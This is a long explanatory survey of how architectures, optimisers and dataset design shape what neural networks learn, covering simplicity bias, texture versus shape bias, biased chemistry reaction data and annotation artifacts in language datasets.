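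A short description is not enough to make a function likely. The parity function, which gives 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd, can be computed by a very short program. But flipping any single bit changes the answer, so random networks almost never produce it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026), however, uses description length to predict which features a network learns.

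**Saddle-to-saddle dynamics.** In some training runs the loss stays flat for a long time, drops suddenly, and then flattens again. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) traces these stages to saddle points, which are weight settings where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. The best solution for a network with one unit (a neuron, convolutional filter or attention head) is also a point of zero gradient for a larger network of the same type. If the starting weights are very small, training approaches this point and slows down. Eventually another unit grows, and training moves towards the best solution with two units.

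In simplified attention models, the stages arise because large weights grow faster than small ones. Suppose two units start at 0.010 and 0.005, and each grows at a rate equal to its square. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached only 0.0099. In networks without activation functions, the order of the stages depends on the data instead. The combinations of inputs most strongly correlated with the output grow fastest, in all the units at once. When the correlations were equally strong, every plateau except the first disappeared. If people had collected the data in a way that exaggerated one correlation, such a network would learn it earlier.

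The full analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks. Large random starting weights generally remove the stages, and tanh networks probably do not pass through them in general. Extending the theory to the whole training of deeper networks is still an open problem, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025). For the first stage, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that one direction dominates in the deeper layers as the weights leave zero by the best route. In layer ℓ, this direction is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other, which is a factor of 2 in layer 16.

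Large language models also learn tasks in a fairly consistent order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed 91 small tasks through the training of nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Copying came first and multistep arithmetic came late, and the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81. The order was consistent only when success was defined as reaching a fixed accuracy, not a fraction of each model's best score. This order fits the idea that training moves from simple to complex, but the study did not test whether saddle points cause it.

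### Does the optimiser or the parameter space do the work?

Spectral bias and saddle-to-saddle dynamics describe what happens during training, whereas the parameter–function map favours simple functions before training begins. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the map is the main source of generalisation. They point out that networks also generalise well under other training methods, including some that use no gradients. In the studies they cite, ordinary gradient descent and *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, differed in accuracy by at most a few percentage points. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) notes that spectral bias also appears under quasi-Newton training methods.

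More direct evidence comes from comparing training with random sampling. One could draw random weights repeatedly and keep only those that fit the training data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* finds that the functions this procedure would produce closely match those SGD learns, at least in the broad distribution of their complexity. This suggests that SGD mostly learns functions that occupy a large share of the parameter space.

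The two-weight model shows why such a match cannot settle the question. If we draw both weights from the same bell curve centred on zero and keep only the pairs that fit the data, those pairs centre on (1, 2). If we instead run gradient descent from every pair we draw, the final weights have exactly the same distribution as the pairs we kept. Gradient descent has a definite bias here, but it happens to be the same as the bias of the parameter space.

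The match depends on the optimiser. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, divides each weight's step by an estimate of its gradient's recent size. In this example, that gives both weights equal steps, so training from zero ends at about (1.67, 1.67). The second input contributes 3.33 units of the prediction instead of 4. The model, data and parameter space are the same, so the difference comes from the optimiser alone.

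The tanh experiment has a similar limitation. Larger starting weights weaken the preference for simple functions, but they also change how training proceeds, and Zhang and colleagues show that this can affect the order in which a network learns. The paper reporting the experiment does not claim that the optimiser is irrelevant. It separates the question of why large networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better, and accepts that SGD may add useful preferences of its own, probably by helping networks learn features. The paper's evidence on the first question is good, but it is much weaker on which of two similarly accurate solutions training will choose.

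### How activation functions change the preference

If much of the preference comes from the architecture, changing the architecture should change it. Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) by learning the activation function. They represented the function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a fresh network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve performance on held-out data. They measured complexity by how much a network's output rose and fell along straight lines between training examples.

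On four standard image-classification datasets, learned activation functions gave little or no improvement. A search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. The results changed when the networks had to predict the class number as a quantity from the same images, so that a picture of a 7 should give the output 7. Accuracy fell for all the networks, but learned activation functions helped considerably, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. The level of complexity that works best therefore depends on how people frame the task as well as on the images.

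Tables of data were another exception. In a table, a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Across 16 datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data by a series of thresholds. Learned activation functions closed the gap. These results qualify the earlier finding by Goldblum and colleagues that an image network can predict labels in tables well. Accuracy peaked at a different level of complexity in each dataset, and for some a low level was best.

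Teney and colleagues also report that different activation functions can lead a network to use different features of an image when more than one predicts the label. The search selects a function by its performance on held-out data, so if those data contain the same distortion as the training data, nothing in the search favors a function that avoids it. A strong preference for simplicity can also hinder learning when labels are noisy. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work in which researchers constructed noisy datasets of yes-or-no inputs on which transformers fail for this reason.

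### Adam, SGD and newer optimisers

Vasudeva and colleagues compared Adam with gradient descent on classifying points in a plane. One class formed a single cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary between the classes is bent. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used only the horizontal position, while Adam learned a bent one that used both coordinates. The researchers proved this difference for a two-layer ReLU network with unlimited data, a simplified loss and a version of Adam without its running averages. The same pattern appeared in experiments with ordinary Adam and a finite dataset.

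Adam was only 0.32 percentage points more accurate than SGD on new points from the same clusters. The gap was much larger when the test data differed from the training data. In one experiment, a two-layer network had to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and 2s. Each training image had a small coloured patch in the corner, red for 0 and green for the others, and the colours were swapped in the test images. The network trained with SGD scored 66.6%, and the one trained with Adam scored 86%.

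In a harder test, Vasudeva and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit matched it in 95% of the training images. They measured each network's accuracy on the combination of digit and vehicle it handled worst. The network trained with SGD scored 0.8% and the one trained with Adam scored 14.2%, so both relied heavily on the digit. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, the scores rose to 71.0% and 84.7%. Both networks had therefore learned a good deal about the vehicles without using it, and the one trained with Adam had learned more.

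These results help explain the dispute about optimisers. Two algorithms can give almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data while relying on different features, and the difference shows only when those features predict different labels. Comparisons on representative data therefore tend to understate how much the optimiser matters. Adam is not always the better choice, however. Vasudeva and colleagues point out that simplicity bias can help when new data resemble the training data, and cite a study of image networks in which gradient descent generalised better.

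Newer methods try to change the order of learning. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* first moves the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that, in a simplified attention model, this method slowed the learning of all features early in training, but the features took more similar times to learn than under gradient descent. A version of the method for language models takes more than six times as long as AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

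They therefore looked for a way to get a similar effect with less computation by changing the data. They used a small model to identify examples whose loss stayed high, then trained larger models on those examples more often. When they fine-tuned language models of up to 2.7 billion parameters on mathematics, using either AdamW or a newer optimiser called Muon, this improved accuracy by up to 18% (relative). The theory concerns a much simpler model, so the gain does not prove that weaker simplicity bias caused it. Extra training on difficult problems could also have helped in other ways. The method also assumes that examples with a high loss contain something worth learning, but wrongly labelled examples can have a high loss too.

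## What assumptions do dataset designers build in?

Gangavarapu and colleagues changed what their networks learned by changing how often each example appeared. Dataset designers also influence what networks learn when they decide where to find cases, how to sort them, what to discard and which altered copies to add. Each decision rests on an assumption and makes some generalisations more likely than others.

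| Choice | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Source of the cases | The places people collect from resemble the setting where the model will be used |
| Categories | The listed classes capture the differences that matter |
| Settling disagreement | Each case has one right label, and most labellers will find it |
| Quality filter | Material unlike the approved kind has little to teach |
| Tokens | Strings that are frequent in a sample of text make good units |
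| Altered copies | The alteration never changes the correct answer |

### Where the cases come from

The photographs in ImageNet came from search engines. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, report that about 45% of its images come from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. They cite a test in which a classifier trained on ImageNet recognised bridegrooms less well in images from Pakistan or India than in images from North America and Western Europe. Similarly, a system trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrities' faces, will probably do worse on the general public, as Parraga, More and colleagues (2022) point out in *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research*.

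Suresh and Guttag use the term "representation bias" for datasets that contain too few examples from some part of the population. This can happen even when the sample matches the population's proportions. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a proportional sample of 10,000 people contains 500 of its members. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so an average estimated from those 500 people is typically about 4.4 times as far off as one estimated from the other 9,500, if both groups are equally varied.

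Overall accuracy also hides the problem. If the model's error rate for the small group rises from 10% to 30%, its total error rate rises by only one percentage point. Designers may therefore need to collect extra cases from a small group, even though this makes the data less representative of the population. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an imaginary smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces and improves once the engineer adds enough photographs of women. Adding photographs helps because the detector lacked examples, but it would not correct wrong labels.

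A collection's origin also leaves patterns in its images that a network can recognise. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated a test that Torralba and Efros devised in 2011. Liu and He took a million images from each of three large collections: YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. They then trained a network to identify each image's collection. The network was right on 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% by chance. Twenty researchers who could browse the training images for as long as they liked averaged 45.4%.

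Compression artefacts and similar technical traces explain only part of this. When Liu and He shrank every image to 32×32 pixels, the network still scored 68.4%. They also split a single collection at random into three parts. With few enough images, a network could memorise which part each one belonged to, but it did no better than chance on new images. The differences between the real collections are therefore systematic, and a shared source makes them smaller. Of the 20 possible trios from six collections, the four with the lowest scores all contained both DataComp and LAION, which draw on the same web archive, Common Crawl.

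The test cannot show which collection best represents the world, or whether the differences harm any particular task. But Liu and He trained a network without labels on each of the six collections and found that, on every collection, the network trained on it performed best. A network trained on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, had the best average result.

### Categories and disagreements

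The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog. Many breeds have similar shapes, so a network has to use their coats to tell them apart. If all dogs were in a single class, coat differences would be much less useful for classifying the same photographs. The list of categories thus affects which features are worth learning, even if every label is correct.

When labellers disagree, designers often keep the majority's answer. Suppose 30% of people would find a certain comment insulting. If five randomly chosen people label it, the majority will call it insulting about 16% of the time. With 25 labellers, this falls to about 2%. Adding labellers makes the result more stable, but it also makes the minority's view less likely to appear in the data. Keeping only the majority's answer is reasonable if the disagreement comes from carelessness. If people really do read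 the comment differently, it leaves one group's reading out of the data. Recording the share of labellers who gave each answer would preserve the difference.

### What filters remove and leave behind

Common Crawl's archive contains much text that is useless for training, such as menus and fragments of code. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) describes the usual cleaning steps. A program extracts the text from web pages, applies simple rules and removes near-duplicates. One rule discards any text with curly brackets, because they usually indicate code. Some designers then use a model to score the quality of what is left, for example by how closely it resembles Wikipedia.

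A simple filtering rule can remove more than its designers intended. C4, a widely used web dataset, excludes pages that contain any word on a list of "bad words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that this list was more likely to remove documents that mention certain identities, such as "lesbian" and "gay". A model trained on the remaining pages has less text to learn from about these groups.

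Mansour and Heckel tested whether such choices leave recognisable differences between datasets. They trained a small language model to tell whether a passage came from C4, FineWeb or RefinedWeb, which all draw on Common Crawl and went through similar cleaning. The model was right 74.8% of the time, against a chance rate of one in three. With only C4 and FineWeb to choose from, it scored about 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

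No single feature explained how the classifier told the datasets apart. Removing line breaks, lists and other formatting lowered the score for C4 and FineWeb to 72.4%. A simpler classifier using only word frequencies still scored 63.5%. Filtering may not explain the whole difference, since C4 comes from a single crawl in 2019 and FineWeb from crawls spread over many years.

Language models also reproduce the peculiarities of the datasets they are trained on. Mansour and Heckel took three models, each trained on a different web dataset, and prompted them with only a single token to generate passages. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.15% of the generated passages to the right dataset, almost as high as the 89.76% it achieved on passages from the datasets themselves.

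### How text becomes tokens

Designers also choose the method that divides a language model's text into tokens. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text. Suppose the sample contains "hat" 50 times, "ham" 20 times and "ohm" twice. The letters "h" and "a" occur together 70 times, so "ha" becomes a token. The most frequent pair is then "ha" and "t", which occurs 50 times, so "hat" becomes a token too. The word "hat" is now one token, "ham" is two and "ohm" is three.

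Words from languages that are scarce in the sample also break into more pieces. If a text in one language needs three times as many tokens as its translation, it fills the model's maximum input length three times as fast. Tokens can also hide relationships between strings. If "380" is one token but "381" is split into "38" and "1", the model has to learn from examples that the two numbers are consecutive.

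### Altered copies as instructions

Data augmentation for images usually keeps the original label on each altered copy. The network can fit both the original and the copy only by giving them the same answer, so augmentation in effect trains it to ignore whatever the alteration changes. For example, mirror flipping trains it to ignore the difference between left and right, and cropping trains it not to depend on an object's whole outline.

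Flipping an image preserves its label for photographs of cats but not for text. In many typefaces, a mirrored b looks like a d. If a designer adds a mirrored copy of every letter to a training set with equal numbers of b's and d's, half of the d-shaped pictures will have the label "b", and no classifier can do better than chance on them. Flipping also causes problems with chest X-rays. The heart usually points to the left, but a few people have mirrored organs. A network trained on flipped chest X-rays with the label "normal" learns to treat that condition as normal.

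### Texture or shape?

The instruction that cropping gives a network is harder to judge, and it plays a part in a long dispute about whether networks recognise objects by texture or by shape. The dispute began with *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018; CNNs are convolutional networks). The researchers used a program to make 1,280 images in which one object had the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. ResNet-50's share rose to 81% after it trained on a version of ImageNet whose textures came from randomly chosen paintings, so the architecture does not make the preference for texture inevitable.

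Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) investigated the cause of texture bias in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Networks trained on images with conflicting shapes and textures learned to sort them by shape at least as easily as by texture. The researchers then examined the standard training procedure, which cuts out a random piece covering between 8% and 100% of each image and enlarges it. A small piece of a cat picture still shows fur but rarely the cat's outline. Training on only the centre of each image raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers from 19.5% to 28.4%.

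They also distorted colours and added blur and noise, which make surface detail less reliable. Combined with larger crops, stronger distortions and longer training, this brought the share to 62.2%. The largest single gain, about 13 percentage points, came from requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the image. But accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Ignoring the outline helped with the task ImageNet's designers set, even though people do not recognise objects that way.

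Later researchers found faults in the test. In the conflicting images, the texture also fills the background, so it covers a larger area than the shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised networks' shape scores without retraining. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either property. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Their test uses clearer images that show only a shape or only a texture. On it, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older images.

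Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time instead of making two kinds conflict. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the images into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. It kept only 28% with a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up small parts such as ears and wheels. With the 6×6 grid, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with a modern training procedure kept 62%.

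These results suggest that "texture" was too narrow a description. Older networks relied on several kinds of local detail and made little use of the overall arrangement. The original finding better supports the claim that training choices can change which information a network uses. Burgert and colleagues also found that the information models rely on varies by field, with medical-imaging models relying more on colour and satellite-image models more on texture.

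### How recent models score

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, choose shape more often than ResNet-50 does. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) report rates of 53% to 74% on the original images in which shape and texture conflict. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape both in OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned images, and in DINOv2, which learns from images alone, so text is not the only possible cause. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still favour texture, but that adding language guidance during training moved them towards shape.

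The highest scores come from a training schedule that imitates how human sight develops. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) started with blurred, low-contrast images in weak colours and gradually made them sharper. ResNet-50 then chose shape 90% of the time, compared with 34% after normal training on the same photographs. A milder version reached 70% and was also slightly more accurate than normal training. Most of the effect came from contrast, which gave 73% when changed alone, compared with 41% for blur alone.

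Large commercial models from 2025 had trouble recognising characters from silhouettes alone. In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) asked models to name 1,160 Pokémon characters from full-colour pictures and from silhouettes. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 79% to 49%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 78% to 23% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 65% to 53%. Baranwal and colleagues attribute the losses to a reliance on texture, but a silhouette also removes colour and every line inside the outline. They acknowledge that the small size of the pictures, at most 200 pixels across, may also have contributed.

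A test with invented objects suggests the opposite. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) taught five vision-language models a made-up name for an object, then altered the object step by step. Like people, the models were less willing to keep using the name after a change of shape than after a change of texture, although they were generally more willing than people to extend names to altered objects. A model can therefore treat shape as important in naming an object and still struggle to identify an object from its outline.

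Shape and texture are also only one pair of cues among many. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families on seven other cue conflicts. In one, the coarse detail of an image showed one object and the fine detail another. People followed the fine detail 20.5% of the time, compared with 39.6% for an InternVL model and 55.9% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. When two pictures were shown side by side, the same Gemma model named the left one 72.2% of the time, compared with 51.2% for people.

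Written instructions could almost completely correct the preference for one side, but had much less effect on the choice between coarse and fine detail. Several of the cues that resisted instructions were only weakly present in what the image-processing part of the model passes to the language part. Gavrikov and colleagues overcame this limit by adding a few trained inputs to the image-processing part without changing its weights. These inputs directed the models to the chosen level of detail, or to the foreground or background, in 87% to 99% of cases.

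## Which human habits leave traces that models learn?

Dataset designers often use records that other people made for their own purposes, and those people's habits shape the data before anyone filters or sorts them. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear example from chemistry. It covers crystals in which small organic molecules called amines are built into a framework of metal and oxygen atoms. Chemists make these crystals by heating the ingredients with water in a sealed vessel. Different amines give different structures, so chemists looking for new materials should try as many amines as possible.

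Chemists use a few amines far more often than the rest. The main database of crystal structures contained 415 amines, but the 70 most common, or 17%, appeared in 79% of the structures. Jia and colleagues checked whether there were practical reasons to prefer the popular amines. They picked 55 amines, 27 popular and 28 rare or absent from the database. Major suppliers sold all of them, and the two groups did not differ significantly in price.

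They then ran 548 experiments, about ten for each amine, choosing the acidity and the quantity of amine at random. The students who ran the reactions and graded the crystals did not know which amines were popular. At least one experiment produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). A difference of that size could easily arise by chance, so popularity did not predict success.

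Jia and colleagues suggest that chemists choose what they already know works, from their own experience, a supervisor or the literature. Each new publication then makes a popular amine more familiar. The laboratory's own notebooks showed a similar pattern. Over three years, three students had run 557 reactions of one type, nearly all at pH 8, the value in the first published report. But the random experiments produced crystals over a wide range of pH.

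### Training on human choices and random ones

Jia and colleagues tested how such habits affect a model by comparing two training sets that covered the same 37 amines. One contained reactions that people had chosen, and the other random reactions. The test set was 110 new random reactions with 11 other amines. For each training set, they tried six kinds of classifier and kept the best.

| | Human-chosen reactions | Random reactions |
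|---|---|---|
| Size of training set | 467 | 370 |
| Accuracy on the test set | 69% | 79% |
| Recall (share of successful reactions that the model predicted) | 46% | 85% |

Only 41 of the test reactions succeeded, so always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time. The model trained on human choices did slightly better. The two models disagreed about 23 reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted that all 23 would fail, the other predicted that all 23 would succeed, and 16 of them succeeded.

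The remaining difference that could explain this gap is the range of conditions that people tried. Both training sets contained the same amines, which rules out the popularity of certain amines, and the students had recorded their failures as well as their successes, which rules out missing failures.

The best classifier for each training set was a k-nearest-neighbour model. It finds the most similar reactions in its training set (two for the human-chosen data and five for the random data) and bases its prediction on their outcomes. Its inductive bias is the assumption that similar reactions have similar outcomes, which helps only if the training set contains reactions like the one being predicted. The random reactions were closer, on average, to the test reactions. A narrow set of human choices can therefore harm a learner that has no layers or gradient descent. The experiment does not show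 whether a deep network would perform better or worse with the same data.

The test also favoured the random training set, because a similar random procedure had generated the test reactions. A later round of 100 experiments, on reactions that only one of the two models expected to succeed, gave a more balanced picture. For two amines, each model had made such predictions, and 16 of 20 succeeded for the model trained on human choices, compared with 12 of 20 for the model trained on random reactions. For six more amines, only the model trained on random reactions had made such predictions, and at least one succeeded for each amine. Human choices had produced a model that was fairly reliable within a narrow range but missed many possibilities outside it.

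### Predicting what chemists usually do

Larger collections have the same problem. Sun and David (2024), in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights*, examined tens of thousands of recipes that software had extracted from published papers. Just 7% of the chemical systems accounted for 80% of the solution-based recipes. Recipes for the same system also varied little. In a family of materials that includes a well-known superconductor, 80% of recipes used barium carbonate as the barium source. Yet a one-page article in 2001 had reported that barium peroxide could shorten a student exercise from 12 hours to 4.

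Sun, who helped build the collection, and David conclude that models trained on it capture how chemists think about making materials but offer little new guidance on how to make a novel one. The most useful recipes were the unusual ones, which are too rare to influence a model much. The researchers read some of these themselves and formed a new hypothesis about how solids react, which later experiments supported.

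Deep networks have had the same problem. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) studied the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a widely used reaction that joins two molecular fragments using palladium. They trained networks on more than 10,000 published examples to predict, from the two starting molecules, the class of solvent and the class of base the chemists had used. They compared the networks with a baseline that ignores the molecules and always gives the most popular answers.

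| Task | Popularity baseline | Best feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|
| Base, first guess correct | 76.8% | 80.6% |
| Solvent, first guess correct | 29.8% | 51.7% |
| Solvent, correct answer in first three guesses | 75.5% | 81.2% |

A graph network, which works directly on the atoms and bonds, did no better. Its first guess at the solvent was right 40.6% of the time. Beker and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was significantly better than popularity. This is fair for bases, but it understates the improvement in the first guess for solvents.

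However, these scores measure agreement with the chemist's choice of solvent, which may not have been the best one. A more direct test used 316 pairs of published reactions. The reactions in each pair had the same starting molecules but different conditions, and one had a clearly higher yield, meaning it turned more of the starting material into the desired product. Choosing the more popular conditions identified the higher-yield reaction in 43.7% of pairs. Three previously published models identified it in 35.4%, 47.0% and 51.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is the paper's best evidence that the models had learned what chemists usually do and very little about what works best.

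Newer models have beaten the popularity baseline. In *Predicting reaction conditions*, Ball, Horvath and colleagues (2025) reused a set of patented reactions from the earlier study and marked which bonds form and break in each reaction. A network using these descriptions did significantly better than the popularity baseline. *Data-driven recommendation of agents, temperature, and equivalence ratios for organic synthesis* (2025) also reports a model that outperforms both the popularity baseline and a baseline that copies the conditions of the most similar known reaction.

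These results show that networks can learn more than which conditions are popular overall, but not that the networks learned which conditions work. A model can also improve its score by learning which conditions are popular for one type of molecule or in one laboratory. Ball and colleagues found that a simple search for similar reactions did about as well as the older type of network. They point out that similar reactions may need similar conditions, but may also come from the same laboratory.

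### Failures that nobody publishes

Chemists also publish far more successes than failures. Suppose solvent A works in 40 of 100 attempts and solvent B in 6 of 10. If chemists publish only the successes, the literature contains 40 reactions with A and 6 with B. Nobody can work out either success rate from these counts, and a model that relies on frequency will rank A above B, even though B works more often.

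Boser, Spies and Glorius (2026), in *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, set out the condition under which a record without failures still ranks reactions correctly. The published successes must be a random sample of all the reactions that would succeed. In that case,

P(published | reaction) = c × P(works | reaction),

where c is the same for every reaction. A model that predicts which reactions appear in the literature will then also rank them by their chance of success. In the example, c is ten times as large for A as for B, because chemists try A ten times as often. The habit of choosing familiar options therefore makes the missing failures harder to correct for.

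According to Boser and colleagues, models trained on such data tend to overestimate yields and do badly at identifying reactions that will fail. The networks that Beker and colleagues built to predict yields learned little from the published data. The average yield in the data was 77%. The best network was off by 15.6 percentage points on average, while predicting 77% every time was off by 16.3.

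Robotic screening systematically tests many combinations and finds a much larger share of low yields than the literature contains. *Yield Smarter, Not Harder* cautions that this gap has several causes. Screening deliberately includes unpromising combinations, and small errors in dispensing tiny volumes can also affect the results. Screening data therefore have distortions of their own, even though they include more failures.

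Failed reactions can improve a model's predictions when successful examples are scarce. *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* (Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues, 2025) adapted a transformer trained on patented reactions to a narrow class of reactions. With only 22 successful examples, ordinary further training gave an accuracy of 54.9%, while a method that also learned from 748 unsuccessful outcomes reached 58.6%. With 220 successful examples, ordinary training did better, reaching 68.5% compared with 63.2%.

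General-purpose language models may also have absorbed the literature's bias toward successful reactions. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) tested twelve models on 640 unpublished reactions from their company's laboratory, half of which had succeeded. Most of the models, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted success too often, but Anthropic's Claude models did not. A shortage of published failures would explain the general pattern, but the study did not test for causes, and this explanation would also have to account for the Claude models' results.

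The model that Jia and colleagues trained on human choices made the opposite mistake and was too pessimistic. Its training data included failures but covered few conditions. To predict the direction of a model's errors, one therefore needs to know which human habits affected its training data, not only that people produced it.

### Recognising the chemist

Individual people and laboratories also have recognisable styles. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) recall a meeting at which an experienced chemist glanced at some compounds and attributed one to a colleague. To test whether a model could do the same, they selected 1,815 authors from ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their biological effects. Each had published more than 600 molecules. They described each molecule by a list of the small arrangements of atoms it contains, and trained a classifier based on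 decision trees to predict its author.

The classifier's first guess was correct 27% of the time, and its first five guesses included a correct author 60% of the time. Guessing the five most frequent authors would include a correct one only 0.15% of the time. The test molecules had different core structures from the training molecules, so the classifier was not just matching near-copies. A guess counted as correct if it named any author of the paper, and many of the authors were probably heads of laboratories, so the "style" is closer to a research group's than to one person's.

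In the second step, Blevins and Quigley trained another model to predict whether a molecule would be active against a given protein. Its inputs were the protein's name and the first classifier's 1,815 author probabilities, with no description of the molecule. They measured its performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen active molecule higher than a randomly chosen inactive one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

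| Information in addition to the protein | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 0.517 |
| Author probabilities | 0.652 |
| Molecular structure | 0.656 |
| Author probabilities and structure | 0.658 |

Blevins and Quigley conclude that a model can predict activity largely by inferring which chemists' work a molecule resembles and which proteins those chemists tend to study. However, the author probabilities are derived from the molecule's structure and may preserve most of it. In the paper's own check, simple models could recover individual structural features from these probabilities, typically with an AUROC of about 0.9, so the second model had indirect access to a good deal of chemistry.

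Blevins and Quigley interpret the same check as a sign that published molecules fall into a narrow range of styles, so that recognising the style already reveals much of the structure. Both interpretations fit the results. A useful control would be to compress the structures into 1,815 scores unrelated to authors. If those scores predicted activity equally well, the result would not be specific to authorship. Another test would be to use molecules by authors who do not appear in the training data, which Blevins and Quigley recommend for future benchmarks. The study shows that style is easy to detect and could serve as a shortcut, but it does not establish that models given the full structure use it. The structure-based model was also simple and scored modestly, so the comparison may not hold for stronger models.

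### Crowdworkers' phrasing

The evidence is clearer in language, where researchers can remove the information a model needs to answer correctly. In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. To build the best-known datasets, researchers showed crowdworkers a first sentence and asked them to write a second one for each label.

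*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) found that crowd workers relied on a few convenient strategies when they wrote a second sentence to go with a given one. To contradict the first sentence, they often used a negative word such as "nobody". To write a sentence that followed from the first, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a neutral sentence, they tended to add a detail that the first did not mention.

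A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each example chose the right label about 67% of the time in one dataset and 53% in another. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The second sentence alone cannot determine how it relates to the first, so the classifier must have relied on regularities in how people wrote the examples. The chemistry result is harder to interpret, because a molecule's structure does affect its activity.

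Some of the habits that models learn are specific to the individual workers who write the training examples. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three language datasets in which a small number of workers had written most of the examples. Models became more accurate when they also received an identifier for the worker, and they could recognise the most productive workers from their writing. They often did worse on examples by workers who were not represented in the training set. People who rate language models' answers can similarly leave traces of their preferences.

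### Marks from cameras and hospitals

Some traces come from how people record a case and are unrelated to its content. Blevins and Quigley take their title from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. They reproduce an example by Lapuschkin and colleagues in which an image classifier correctly recognised a photograph of a horse, but a heatmap of what influenced the decision showed that it had relied mainly on the photographer's watermark in the corner. The watermark helped only because pictures with it tended to show horses.

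Hospitals leave similar traces on X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on images from two American institutions. About 34% of the images from one showed pneumonia, and about 1% from the other. A network could identify an image's institution more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place at the image's edge to show left and right.

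Because the two hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia, recognising the hospital is a good way to predict the disease. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two, but only 0.815 on images from a third.

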